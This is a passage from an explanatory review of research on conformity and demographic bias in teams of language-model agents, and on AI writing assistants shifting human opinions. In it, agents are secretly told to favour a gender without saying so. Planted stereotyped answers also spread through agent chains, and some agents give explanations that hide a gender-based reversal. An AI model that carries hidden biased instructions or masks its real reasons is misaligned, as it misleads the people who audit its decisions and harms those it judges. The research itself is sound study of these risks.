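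Adding up the influence of individual peers may be the wrong way to predict whether a group will agree. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) found that agents who moved further toward a single neighbour's opinion formed less united groups. How agents responded to a unanimous group predicted unity much better. This fits Asch's finding that unanimity matters more than numbers, though a lone dissenter has not always reduced conformity in models as it did in his experiments.

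The formula also predicts that starting opinions matter above the threshold, because a group that starts far enough on B's side stays there. The evidence on this is mixed. De Marzo and colleagues' later experiments on political positions found that a 90% starting majority could override a model's leaning. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had agents exchange written messages over several rounds and scored the opinions in them. The groups usually reached agreement, but their final opinions depended little on their starting opinions and strongly on the subject and the model's own bias. In such groups, a minority opinion that matches the model's leaning could displace a majority opinion that conflicts with it.

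### Why a fixed bias cannot produce a reversal

Okawa's formula explains amplification well but cannot explain the other two outcomes of the naming game. If b is zero, A and B are interchangeable, so each must win equally often across many groups. If b is positive and agents conform, a large group starts with a lead for A, and both terms in the bracket then push toward A in every later round. Small groups can end on B by chance, but not most of the time.

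The same is true of a simple version of the naming game that Flint and colleagues use for comparison. Its agents keep a list of words they have heard, and an agent that knows both words picks one of them with a fixed probability. Groups of these agents amplify a leaning, and larger groups do so more reliably, but no group ever creates a bias from neutrality or reverses an existing one.

Both outcomes become possible once the bias can change with experience. Suppose b/T is 0.05 in the first round, as before, but −0.15 in every later round, when agents have something to remember. With a pull of 2, the share choosing A falls from 52.5% to 47.5%, 37.8%, 21.8% and 7.2%, and ends at about 1.5%. Someone who tested these agents one at a time with an empty memory would have predicted that the group would favor A. If b/T were zero in the first round, the same test would have shown no bias.

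The Q and M table shows a change of this kind in a real model, which had no clear leaning at the first two encounters but leaned toward M at the third. The table also suggests that researchers can measure individual bias more fully by giving a lone agent pairs of made-up, mirror-image histories and checking whether its answers mirror each other too.

It is unclear how often memory changes a leaning enough to matter in debates and opinions. Okawa's agents mostly saw only the previous round, so they had little history to respond to, and no one has yet shown a reversal outside the matching game. Llama switched from "straight" to "gay" only in groups of at least six agents, so a study of pairs could easily miss such reversals.

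## Demographic bias in teams of agents that make decisions

Unlike players of the matching game, teams of agents that screen job applicants or assess loan requests judge people. The later agents in such a team often read the earlier ones' conclusions and reasoning. Researchers have started to test whether this makes a team's decisions more biased than those its members make alone, with conflicting results.

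### A chain of agents choosing between people

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) adapts 70 scenarios from an earlier benchmark, such as deciding who should get a donated kidney, a work visa or a job. The original questions concerned one person at a time, and models mostly gave the same safe answer whoever the person was. The adapted questions compare three candidates of different ages, genders and races whose descriptions are otherwise similar.

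Each agent divides a probability of 1 among the three candidates and gives a reason. In the basic set-up, four agents running on the same model answer one after another, and each reads the reasons of all the agents before it. The eight models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are all old now.

The researchers measure bias with the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for inequality of income. It is zero if every candidate gets a third. With three candidates, the formula in the paper comes to

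G = 2 × (largest probability − smallest probability) / (k − 1)

where k is the number of candidates. Suppose one agent answers 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the next answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula gives 0.4 and then 0.6. The paper's own worked example gets 0.267 and 0.4, because it divides by k instead of k − 1. The slip is harmless for the main results, which use the *relative Gini*: the average coefficient at one place in the chain divided by the average for the first agent. In the example it is 1.5 either way.

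The paper's tables follow the worked example, judging by the entropies reported alongside them, so their values can be converted into the average gap, in percentage points, between the most and least favoured candidates.

| Model | Gap, first agent | Gap, fourth agent | Relative Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 24 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-Max | 21 | 32 | 1.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 58 | 1.42 |
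| GPT-4o | 12 | 16 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 28 | 1.39 |
| GLM-4v | 23 | 29 | 1.29 |
| Step-1 | 10 | 13 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22 | 18 | 0.80 |

Li and colleagues describe the amplification as consistent, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's agents became more even-handed along the chain.

Giving the agents different professions or duties did not stop bias from rising in most models. With DeepSeek-V3, an agent told to evaluate the earlier judgements reduced the gap from 22 points to 14, below the first agent's 17, but the summariser that followed brought it back to 22.

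The researchers also tried layouts with more links, in which several agents work side by side between a judge at the start and a summariser at the end. In the fully connected version, GPT-4o's gap grew from 10 to 21 points, which was more than in the plain chain, while DeepSeek-R1's grew less. When they placed four fully connected units in a row, GPT-4o's gap reached 20 points after the first unit and 24 after the second, then stopped growing. Under Okawa's formula, that looks like a group below the conformity threshold.

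Li and colleagues counted the top choices of the last agent in a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents and found that it favoured younger people, women and Black people.

### Decisive answers and biased answers

A higher Gini coefficient means a more decisive answer, which may or may not be more biased. In one transcript, Qwen-Max agents chose between kidney patients aged 50, 80 and 90. The first agent gave the youngest patient 80% and the last gave him 90%, both reasoning that he would benefit for longer. This increase raises the coefficient, but people would disagree about whether favoring him is age discrimination or good medicine.

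The instructions also encouraged the behaviour the experiment was meant to detect. Li and colleagues told the agents to consider age, race and gender and to decide whom to prioritise. An agent could score zero only by splitting its vote exactly evenly, and agents usually answered in tenths, which makes an exact three-way split impossible. A Gemini agent explained that it had answered 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to be as even as it could, but this still leaves a gap of 10 points, close to where GPT-4o and Step-1 started.

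The word "prioritise" is ambiguous in some of the scenarios. In one, the question is whether a website should permanently suspend a user over a post that borders on hate speech. A chain of DeepSeek-R1 agents raised the share of a 100-year-old Hispanic woman from 50% to 70%, but it is unclear whether she was being prioritised for leniency or for suspension. The candidates can also differ in ways relevant to the decision. Of three applicants for a job as team leader, only one had launched a diversity initiative, which GPT-4o's agents cited in that applicant's favour. Another was described as having 100 years of experience.

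These problems especially weaken the finding about younger people, women and Black people, which is based only on the last agent's top choices in one model, DeepSeek-V3. If confidence merely rises along a chain, the top choices are the same at the end as at the start, so counting them shows that the model has a leaning but not that interaction strengthened it. The basic experiment also has no control in which one agent reconsiders its own answer four times.

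Agents usually became more confident after reading other agents' reasons, although they had learned nothing new about the candidates. Often the reasons barely contained a new argument. For example, in a transcript about a dating app, an agent playing a lawyer repeated word for word the reason given by an agent playing an engineer.

### Leanings that arrive in the prompt

A team's instructions, or a document it reads, can also bias it. Li and colleagues tested this with a visa case in which the applicants were 40, 60 and 90 years old. A Gemini agent had split its vote 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 among them, in that order. The researchers then added one sentence for the agents to consider: "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society." The first agent now answered 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the next three all answered 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

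The sentence widened the gap between the youngest and the oldest applicant from 10 points to 50 before the agents interacted, and reading one another's reasons added another 10. In their reasons, the first two agents pointed out that real visa decisions must not discriminate by age, race or gender, but the last two left this out. This is a single case, and the agents explained that they were following the instruction to use the sentence, but it shows how a chain of agents can drop a caveat but keep the conclusion it qualified.

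Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, had teams of agents predict which students would fail a course. They secretly told some of the agents to favour women, or men, in borderline cases and not to mention it. They then compared the predictions with those of the same team without the secret instruction, and measured the effect by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. For example, if the agents are told to favour women, and women's predicted failure rate falls from 40% to 25% while men's rises from 40% to 45%, the effect is 0.20.

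Their largest team had three agents. The first summarised patterns in the data and the second made predictions. If a prediction matched a conventional statistical model's, the team used the statistical model's answer. If the two differed, the third agent, a judge, decided. The researchers gave the instruction to one agent at a time and then to all three. The table shows the results for the instruction to favour women in a mathematics course.

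| Model | Sum of the three separate effects | All three agents instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that teams amplify bias beyond the sum of its parts. Only the results for Gemini 3 clearly support this. The excess for GPT-5.4 is within the margin of error, and the other three models fall short of the sum. The margins of error are wide because the test set for mathematics contains only about 79 students.

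The result for Gemini 3 also has a fairly mundane explanation, which doesn't require any agent to become more convinced by listening to another. If only the predictor is instructed to favour women, it disagrees with the statistical model more often, but an impartial judge can overrule it. If only the judge is instructed to favour women, it has few cases to decide. When both are, the predictor sends more cases to the judge, and the judge lets the biased predictions through.

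### Whose arguments prevail

Personas can bias a team's decisions even when nobody has told the agents to favour a group. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2026) gave pairs of agents opposing answers written in advance, then swapped their personas so that, for example, the same argument came once from a man and once from a woman. The agents either worked on 455 graduate-level science questions or tried to persuade each other about 854 political, ethical and social claims. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

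Men and White people were generally the least persuasive personas. With GPT-4o, an agent described as White won over a partner without a persona 66% of the time, about 10 points less than an agent of any other race. On the science questions, agents playing men or White people also adopted their partner's answer more readily. After five rounds of discussion, groups settled on the women's answer about 8% more often than on the men's. As a result, GPT-4o groups ended up about 10% more accurate when the Black personas started with the right answer and the White personas with the wrong one than when the answers were swapped.

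With Gemini 1.5 Pro, Black persuaders succeeded with White listeners more often than White persuaders did with Black listeners, and this difference grew from 10% to 27% as the researchers added persuaders.

Here the groups with less power in society had the advantage, so a minority group's usual view could spread. But agents also favoured their own group. In the persuasion task with Gemini 1.5 Pro, agents changed their minds 34% of the time across all pairs of races, and 46% of the time when both agents were the same race. The pattern was similar for the other models and for gender, except that on the science questions Gemini agents yielded slightly less to agents of their own race. The favouritism fits Soffer and colleagues' finding that models yield less to a majority with a different colour label.

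Agents show the same favouritism when they hand out rewards. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) split 64 agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent then chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others, where more points for one always meant fewer for the other. Agents tended to favour a recipient from their own group over one from the other group. This preference disappeared when the researchers described the other group as human.

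Favouritism of this kind hurts small groups even if every group practises it equally. In a team with eight White personas and two Black ones, each White agent has seven colleagues who are more receptive to its arguments, and each Black agent has one. That could cancel or outweigh the Black personas' persuasive advantage. Li, Liu and Feng used equal numbers on the science questions and gave all the persuaders in a debate the same persona, so their results do not show which effect would be larger in a mixed team.

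### Comparing teams with single agents

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, tested single agents and teams on questions with three possible answers. The right answer was that nobody can tell, and the other two expressed stereotypes. Teams of four agents discussed each question under instructions to cooperate, debate or compete. In some teams the agents belonged to the social groups the question was about, and in others they belonged to no group.

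The researchers count a conversation as robust if no agent gives a stereotyped answer at the end. These results, for GPT-4.1-mini on BBQ, show the largest difference between conditions in their main comparison.

| | Agents from the groups in question | Agents without a group |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 86% | 93% |
| Team, cooperating | 84% | 93% |
| Team, debating | 78% | 93% |
| Team, competing | 27% | 87% |

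Nguyen and colleagues interpret the lower figures for teams as a sign that communication amplifies bias, but a team of four also has four chances to fail. If each agent independently avoided stereotypes 86% of the time, all four would do so in only about 56% of conversations. Agents that share a model tend to fail on the same questions, so even if communication had no effect, we would expect a figure between 56% and 86%. The cooperating and debating teams fall within that range, so they give no clear evidence that communication increased bias. The competing teams do, because their 27% is far lower than the number of agents could explain. Their set-up encouraged agents to defend their group and to try to dominate the conversation.

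Nguyen and colleagues have changed their account of the other two styles. The first version of their paper, from October 2025, reported that cooperation and debate can reduce amplification. In the latest version, a small GPT model's stereotyped answers more than doubled during cooperation and debate and fell slightly during competition. Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly. Qwen 2.5 7B did the opposite, with stereotyped answers more than tripling under competition. The two measures can differ because amplification is a ratio. A team that starts with very few stereotyped answers can double them and still be robust in most conversations.

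Results for financial decisions are more mixed. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 teams of three different models each, drawn from ten that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Twelve teams judged whether 488 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight judged the credit risk of 763 German bank customers. The agents discussed each case for up to five rounds, nearly always until they were unanimous. One measure of bias was the difference in accuracy between decisions about men and decisions about women.

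Discussion usually reduced this difference a little, by a median of 3% for income and 8% for credit compared with a member working alone. Among people who really do earn over $50,000, or really are high credit risks, the gap between the shares of men and women the team identified fell by a median of 80%. Only the gap in precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct, tended to grow, by 6% for income and 10% for credit.

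Individual teams could go either way:

| Team (income decisions) | Gap in accuracy, each model alone | Gap in accuracy, team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8 and 11.5 points | 13.3 to 13.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8 and 10.9 points | 7.7 to 9.2 points |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8 and 8.0 points | 8.0 to 9.9 points |

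Madigan and colleagues emphasise the risk of rare but large increases in bias, up to about ten times that of a single member. Part of that risk comes from measuring change in relative terms, because a gap can shrink by at most 100% but can grow without limit. Almost any team will look much more biased when compared with a member whose own gap is close to zero. The samples are also small. If about a third of the 488 people were women, as in the full dataset, changing the verdict on four of them could move the accuracy gap by about 2.5 points, as much as the gap grew for the first team in the table.

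The prompts also differed, since Madigan and colleagues told the single models not to give reasons but required the agents in teams to explain their decisions. Some of the improvement or harm may therefore come from writing out a reason, not from the other agents. The researchers' advice to test the team itself before using it for lending still holds, because the members' scores did not predict the team's.

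### When a team dilutes a bias

A majority vote amplifies a bias that agents share and reduces it when their biases oppose each other. Suppose three agents independently choose between a man and an equally qualified woman, and each picks the man 60% of the time. A majority vote then picks him 65% of the time. If one of the three instead picks the woman 60% of the time, the vote picks the man only 55% of the time, which is less biased than either of the other two agents.

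That probably explains part of the conflict between the experiments. Li and colleagues mostly used copies of one model, which share a leaning, though mixing two models did not stop the rise. Madigan and colleagues always combined three different models and mostly saw small reductions. But they recorded only the size of each model's gap, not whether it favoured men or women, so we cannot tell whether the teams that improved had members with opposite leanings.

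*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of what happens to a bias that only some agents in a team hold. Teams of five agents predicted income, reoffending or hospital readmission for 1,000 people in each of three datasets. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with a stereotyped one, such as that a candidate cannot earn more than $50,000 "because she is a woman", and compared the outcome with a run without replacements.

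Teams arranged in a chain were the most vulnerable. Bias was measured as the difference between the shares of men and women whom the team correctly identified, among people for whom the true answer was yes. With Qwen3-8B, replacing a single answer in the chain could shift this difference by up to 70 percentage points. When all five agents answered independently, read one another's answers and then voted, the largest shift was 25 points, and it required replacing four of the five answers. In a star-shaped team, replacing the central agent's first answer changed about 27% of the other agents' decisions, while replacing the answers of one to three outer agents changed almost nothing.

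More links protected the teams of Chataigner and colleagues, but tended to increase bias in the experiments of Li and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues. When Nguyen and colleagues ran teams of five GPT-4o-mini agents, 87% of conversations were robust when the agents were linked in a chain and 82% when every agent was linked to every other. These results are compatible because more links expose each agent to more of the others' opinions. When one agent gives a planted answer and the others have already made up their minds, the agents see more disagreement with that answer, but when they share a leaning, they see more agreement with it. The studies also use different measures. One stubborn agent is enough to make a conversation fail for Nguyen and colleagues, but would lose a majority vote in the teams of Chataigner and colleagues.

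The order in which agents speak matters for a similar reason. In a chain, every agent after the first reads someone else's view before forming its own, and the last agent decides alone. A planted answer did more damage the closer it was to the end, because fewer agents were left to correct it. When the researchers sent the result back to the first agent, which had already given its own answer, that agent changed its decision less often than the last agent in an ordinary chain did. This fits the earlier finding by Ni and Zou that a small Qwen model rarely switched to the majority's answer while it could still see its own first answer. However, independent first answers don't reliably reduce bias. Madigan and colleagues also tried a version of their discussions in which every agent wrote a draft before reading the others', and this version was less biased than the other in only one of the three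 teams in the table above.

Models also respond differently to a planted stereotype. Qwen3-8B tended to adopt it. Random planted answers also changed Qwen3-8B's decisions, but mostly not in the stereotyped direction. In chains, Gemma 4 26B moved away from the stereotype, so a planted answer that disparaged a group could shift the model's decisions in that group's favour. These stereotypes were blatant, and a model that resists them might accept subtler ones.

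Showing agents more of each other's reasons can increase bias or help correct errors. When Li and colleagues let DeepSeek agents read only the previous agent's reason instead of all the earlier ones, bias still grew along the chain, but less. In the planted-answer experiment, seeing only one reason was the chain's main weakness, because agents had no second opinion to contradict it. More reasons help if they come from agents that reached their views separately, but do harm if they are copies of the first.

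An agent's explanation can also pass on a bias in a form that is hard to recognise. Chataigner and colleagues read the explanations of Qwen3-8B agents that had changed a correct prediction about income to match the planted stereotype. The agents no longer accepted education and capital gains that had been enough to predict a high income for women, and they began to accept evidence that had been too weak for men. Some agents rejected the argument about gender in their explanations but reversed their decision anyway. The next agent in the chain, or a human auditor, would then read an explanation based on education and capital gains, not on gender.

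## Whether the effect reaches people and later models

When simulated agents converge on a view, people with minority views are harmed only if the result changes what others write and believe, or what later models learn. Most experiments on these effects use a single model that favors a particular view, rather than a group of agents that reached a shared position through discussion.

### Suggestions that take a side

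For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

People given favourable suggestions about social media by a model were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for it, and critical suggestions had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a later survey, 45% of those given favourable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Convenience explains only part of the effect. Participants took just 11.5% of their sentences whole from the model, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post wrote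 differently from the unaided group. When the suggestions contradicted their own views, only 30% of participants noticed the imbalance.

Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, this is good evidence that an assistant that favors one side can change what people write and say they think. It is weaker evidence about everyday use. The model was extreme, with 86% of its full sentences supporting the assigned side, and the survey came straight after the writing, so the shift may have faded within a day. Unaided writers were also almost evenly divided, 35% to 33%, so neither side was a minority. Since the effect was equally strong in both directions, a model could presumably spread a rare opinion as easily as suppress one, depending on which side it favored.

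### A pull toward American writing

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some participants received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, which had not been told to take a side. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

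With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 means identical. Indians moved further toward Americans' unaided style than Americans moved toward Indians'. A simple classifier correctly identified the writer's country from the essay 91% of the time without suggestions and 84% with them. Essays about Diwali written without suggestions mentioned the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while those written with them tended to describe sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

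The study provides less evidence about people's preferences. Among Indians, 13 of 24 unaided writers chose an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of 36 who had suggestions, a difference that could easily be chance. The similarity tests also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so the results are less certain than the reported significance suggests. Some of the convergence may also reflect heavier use of the model, which supplied about 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. Indians are hardly a minority in number, but they have little weight in a model that defaults to Christmas. In this study, they lost mainly detail and style.

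### Ordinary assistants and political opinions

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, in which 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4o then wrote a second paragraph based on the participant's rating, notes or full text. Participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they did so only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

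About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that a model had written some of them. With AI help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Readers' impressions of the writers also became more alike on 22 of 29 attributes.

Making opinions seem more extreme doesn't necessarily move them toward the majority. With AI help, someone who half-supports an unpopular proposal comes across as a firm supporter, so the help could make minority opinions more visible and hesitant ones less so. It does more to hide who is writing than to hide minority opinions. The odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high with AI help, and writers also seemed richer and better educated. Readers may therefore not realize that an opinion comes from a member of a minority group.

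Warning writers about these distortions changed nothing, and telling the model to preserve the writer's stance had no clear effect. Röttger and colleagues generated several drafts and picked the one predicted to distort least, which cut the exaggeration by more than half. But writers preferred the AI version 49% of the time instead of 59%, so developers have little reason to adopt the fix. In a separate experiment with about 8,000 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions 1.4 points further than human ones.

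Assistants may also push opinions in a consistent direction. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine models to rewrite people's posts and arguments as better posts without changing their meaning. When rewriting existing posts, Google's Gemma 3 12B made the text more supportive of every topic tested except atheism, and the other models showed broadly similar patterns. This is compatible with the British results, since an assistant can sharpen both sides of a debate and still favour one.

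A model's stated opinion correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction of its edits. The models' stated opinions of atheism were favourable, but their edits tended to make posts less favourable to it. Asking a model survey questions is therefore not enough to find out whose posts it will weaken.

### How small edits could add up

Tsirtsis and colleagues extend a standard model of social influence to estimate what such edits would do to a whole network. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, a person's new opinion is

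λ × (original opinion) + (1 − λ) × (average of the edited posts they read)

where λ is the person's stubbornness. In the simplest version, the assistant turns an opinion x into

m·x + (1 − m)·ν

Here ν is the opinion that the assistant leaves unchanged, and a smaller m means a stronger pull toward it.

Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5, with λ = 0.2, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.53. Readers move toward what they have read, their next posts start a little higher, and the assistant edits those as well. Opinions settle where

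x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1 × 0.8)

which gives x ≈ 0.586. The total shift of 0.086 is nearly three times the shift from one edit.

This amplifies the model's leaning, but it doesn't necessarily erase differences between people. If people start with different opinions, are equally stubborn and all give equal weight to everyone's posts, the equations shift everyone by the same amount, so the gaps between people are the same as they would have been without the assistant. A minority still loses ground if it opposes the model's leaning and gains ground if it shares it.

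The team also ran simulations on network data from X and Facebook (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*). The links between users were real, but the changes of opinion were simulated. The result shows how far the effect of small edits could spread if people average what they read, but real people may discount or ignore posts that sound machine-written.

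### People who learn from a biased model

The best experiment on repeated exchange between people and AI comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers labeled the groups "more sad" 65% of the time.

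Noise in the answers explains the jump. When the researchers gave the network correct labels but switched 3% of them to "more sad", it reproduced the 3-point bias. When they gave it random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time and never gave the answer found in the other 47%. Random labels have no link to the faces, so the best guess is always the more common label.

New participants then judged faces, saw another answer and could change their own. The table shows how their bias changed from baseline in the first answers they gave, before they saw the other one. Each row describes a separate group of 50 people.

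| Source of the other answers | What participants were told | Change in "more sad" answers | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | +6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | Person | +3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | +2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | +0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

The "AI" label had its largest effect on whether participants switched their answer right after seeing the other one. The more lasting change was in the judgements they made before seeing the other answer. This change was largest when the other answers came from the biased network and participants knew it. In that group, "more sad" answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

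People absorbed part of the network's bias but did not become more biased than the network. Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they ran the loop only once and did not train a second network on the new participants' answers. A network trained on these more biased answers might well amplify the bias again, but they did not test this.

They also tested a demographic bias. When they asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for financial managers, 85% of its pictures showed White men. Participants who saw some of these pictures became more likely to pick a White man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. A control group that saw abstract patterns did not. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can strengthen a stereotype in people, at least for the length of an experiment. On another task, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became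 more accurate, so learning from a model can also help.

### Several agents against one person

Agreement among agents might add to this influence if people treat each agent as a separate voice. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) write in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* that groups of agents can shift users' stated opinions more than individual agents can. They cite an experiment with 93 people by Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*.

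Participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which opposed them on one topic and agreed on the other. Every group received the same scripted arguments, so only the number of speakers differed. When the agents disagreed with participants, those who faced three moved 0.51 points toward the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.16 points away. Three agents were also more persuasive than one on video games, but there was no clear difference on self-driving cars or when the agents agreed with the participant. Five agents were no more persuasive than three.

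This is only weak support for the sentence that cites it. Song and colleagues made four such comparisons, and the two positive results have p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03, above the 0.0125 threshold that a standard correction for four tests would set. The agents were also scripted to be unanimous, so the experiment didn't test agents that reach agreement by themselves. There is far more evidence on one-to-one persuasion. The research described in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) drew on nearly 77,000 people.

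### Three generations of a 10% view

A leaning can also pass from one model to later ones, because developers train new models partly on text that older ones generated. Suppose 10% of human texts on some question express view B. A first model learns this share correctly, but people run it at a sampling temperature of 0.8. If the choice of a single word determines which view a text expresses, the new odds of B are the original odds raised to the power 1/0.8, or 1.25. Odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 15.6, so B appears in 6.0% of the model's output. The table compares later models trained only on the previous model's output with later models whose training sets are half human texts.

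| Model | Share of B, model output only | Share of B, half human text |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Second | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Third | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Eventually | 0% | 3.7% |

The human texts limit the loss of B because they add it back to every training set. If half of the set is human text and 10% of that text expresses B, then at least 5% of the whole set expresses B. Without human texts, each model learns from its predecessor's exaggerated output and exaggerates it further.

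Keeping the original data stops the losses from compounding, but each model still exaggerates the majority when it writes. Preference training can make this exaggeration much stronger. B would then almost vanish from the first model's output and stay nearly absent from later models' output, however much human text the developers kept. If agents write the new text after reading one another's posts, conformity could also shrink B's share before training begins.

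Chance can remove rare views even if no model exaggerates anything. If one text in 1,000 expresses a view and the next training set contains 1,000 texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them expresses it. A model trained only on such a set would have no examples of the view to learn from.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) provides experimental evidence on this route, using Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled by occupation and gender. Repeated training on synthetic biographies widened demographic disparities, most of all when models kept training on their own output. The disparities grew even as the models' perplexity improved, so a developer who tracked only perplexity would have seen progress. The experiment measured unequal results for demographic groups, but not how many opinions survived.

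Finding human text to keep is also getting harder. In the British study, most writers left the AI's paragraph unchanged, so a post under a person's name may reflect a model's leanings. Archives from before chatbots became common avoid this problem, but they contain no minority opinions on questions that have arisen since.

### Evidence from platforms

Each of these studies tests one step, such as a person accepting a suggestion or a model learning from another model's text, usually under conditions chosen to make the effect easy to see. None follows a minority opinion from a discussion among agents into public debate.

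Of these studies, an audit of "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the model Grok adds context to users' posts, comes closest to a live platform. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from its published implementation and ran it on posts about abortion. Grok's context supported the post's position more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. They removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the difference to a line telling Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". One line in a shared prompt can therefore bias the context on a contested subject for everyone who uses the feature, and this line was written to favour views outside the mainstream. The audit measured Grok's text and did not test whether readers changed their minds or stopped posting.

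## What weakens the pull of the majority in a group of agents

Whoever writes the shared prompt for a group of agents decides what the agents see of one another's answers, and this is the easiest thing to change. A developer can also make the answers more random, mix different models, separate the agents into communities, or add agents that never change their answers. Most of these measures reduce agreement, but they may not preserve minority opinions, because a group can disagree more and still never express a view that few people hold.

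### Showing agents less

In the film experiment, ratings stayed mixed when agents with personas did not see the average. Cau and colleagues saw something similar in debates about the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. A hundred agents started with extreme opinions. In the most lopsided version, 90 strongly disagreed that it was the same ship and 10 strongly agreed. In each of 100 rounds, every agent debated a randomly chosen neighbour in a network.

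When the prompt did not list the opinions of an agent's neighbours, the 90/10 split barely changed among agents running on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. With the list, Gemma agents began to change sides, mostly when the listed opinions favoured the change. Agents running on Llama 3.2 3B changed their opinions with or without the list, so hiding it would not have prevented this.

Agents that cannot see one another's answers cannot correct one another's mistakes, but this may be a small loss. On the exam questions that Hao and colleagues used, switching to a peer's answer introduced almost as many errors as it fixed.

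A milder measure lets agents see one another's answers only after they have given their own. Borah and Mihalcea (2024), in *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, tested this with 111 scenarios in which male and female characters divide tasks, such as fixing the computers in a school lab and looking after its sign-in sheet. Each agent first proposed a division without seeing the others' proposals. The agents then held two rounds of discussion and proposed a final division. The bias score is the share of proposals that follow gender stereotypes minus the share that reverse them.

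| Model | Asked once, no group | First proposals in a group | Proposals after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Bias rose during discussion in all three models, though by less than 0.01 for Mistral. In another version, the researchers privately told every agent to claim the same task, which made the first proposals much less stereotyped (0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.25 for Mistral). After discussion, both models were back at 0.57. Independent first proposals therefore did not prevent bias from rising during discussion, although the second-round prompt asked the agents to reach a consensus, which probably explains part of the rise.

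The result in the GPT-4 row also depends on the baseline. Discussion made the group more biased than its first proposals, but the group was still less biased than GPT-4 answering alone.

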